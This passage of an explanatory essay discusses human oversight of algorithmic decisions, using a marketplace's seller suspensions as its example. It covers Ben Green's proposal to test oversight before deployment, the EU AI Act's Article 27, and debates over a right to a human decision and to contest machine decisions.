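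But that doesn't fully answer Green's argument. Marketplace A can tell the 80 honest sellers who remain suspended that a person reviewed their cases, which may make it harder for them to argue that the model is at fault. *Humanwashing* (2026) uses Green's argument to criticise companies that mention a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does.

### Testing oversight before using the system

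Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, in two stages.

In the first stage, an agency would rule out uses that are unjust no matter how accurate the algorithm is. Green believes police facial recognition is one of these. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most decisions. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, they should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

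Developers would begin those tests with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit online, and use the results to improve how people work with the algorithm. They would then test the practitioners who will use it. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if decisions improved and people could oversee it as intended. It would keep monitoring afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

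In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

A company could carry out most of the first stage. For example, the marketplace could give its reviewers 300 old cases with known outcomes, show the model's recommendation in some of them, and count both kinds of error. The marketplace has no city council to approve the results, but a regulator or outside auditor could examine them. According to DLA Piper, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them, and to describe their oversight measures. This is only a partial safeguard, because a company can describe its oversight without testing it.

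Tests before launch also can't show how reviewers will behave after a year with the tool. The monitoring Green proposes is therefore at least as important as the initial approval, but agencies may be tempted to neglect it once they have permission.

### A person to whom one can object

Most of Green's evidence is about whether people catch errors, which is only one of the reasons for human review that Crootof and colleagues list. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* suggests that someone who appeals to a human is usually saying both that the machine got her facts wrong and that she is owed correct treatment as a person. A seller who explains her move to Spain and hears why the employee still doubts her has had a chance to answer the accusation, even if she loses the appeal.

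Critics doubt that a right to a human decision is the best way to provide this. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. If software judged appeals more accurately than employees, requiring an employee to decide them would leave some honest sellers suspended just so that sellers could talk to a person. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to protect either dignity or accuracy. He proposes involving people before, after and above the individual decision instead.

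People disagree partly because they have different rights in mind. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions entirely. Huq's objection is strongest against excluding machines. Under a right to contest, software can still make the first decision, and the seller can get an answer from a person.

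Green argues that a right to human intervention helps people only after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to use it. Psyche warns that a carelessly designed right to appeal could make the harms worse. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found that few of the submissions it analysed considered whether existing forms of human review suit algorithmic decisions. These are good reasons to combine a right to object with checks on the system, so the company also finds errors affecting people who never complain.

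A company that keeps a human reviewer so that people can object to decisions also needs to check whether the reviewer considers their objections, because error rates don't measure this. It could read 50 randomly chosen decisions on appeals from suspended sellers and count how many respond to the seller's evidence, and how many were made by a reviewer with the power to restore the account. If a seller sent a rental contract and the reply doesn't mention it, the reviewer may never have opened it.
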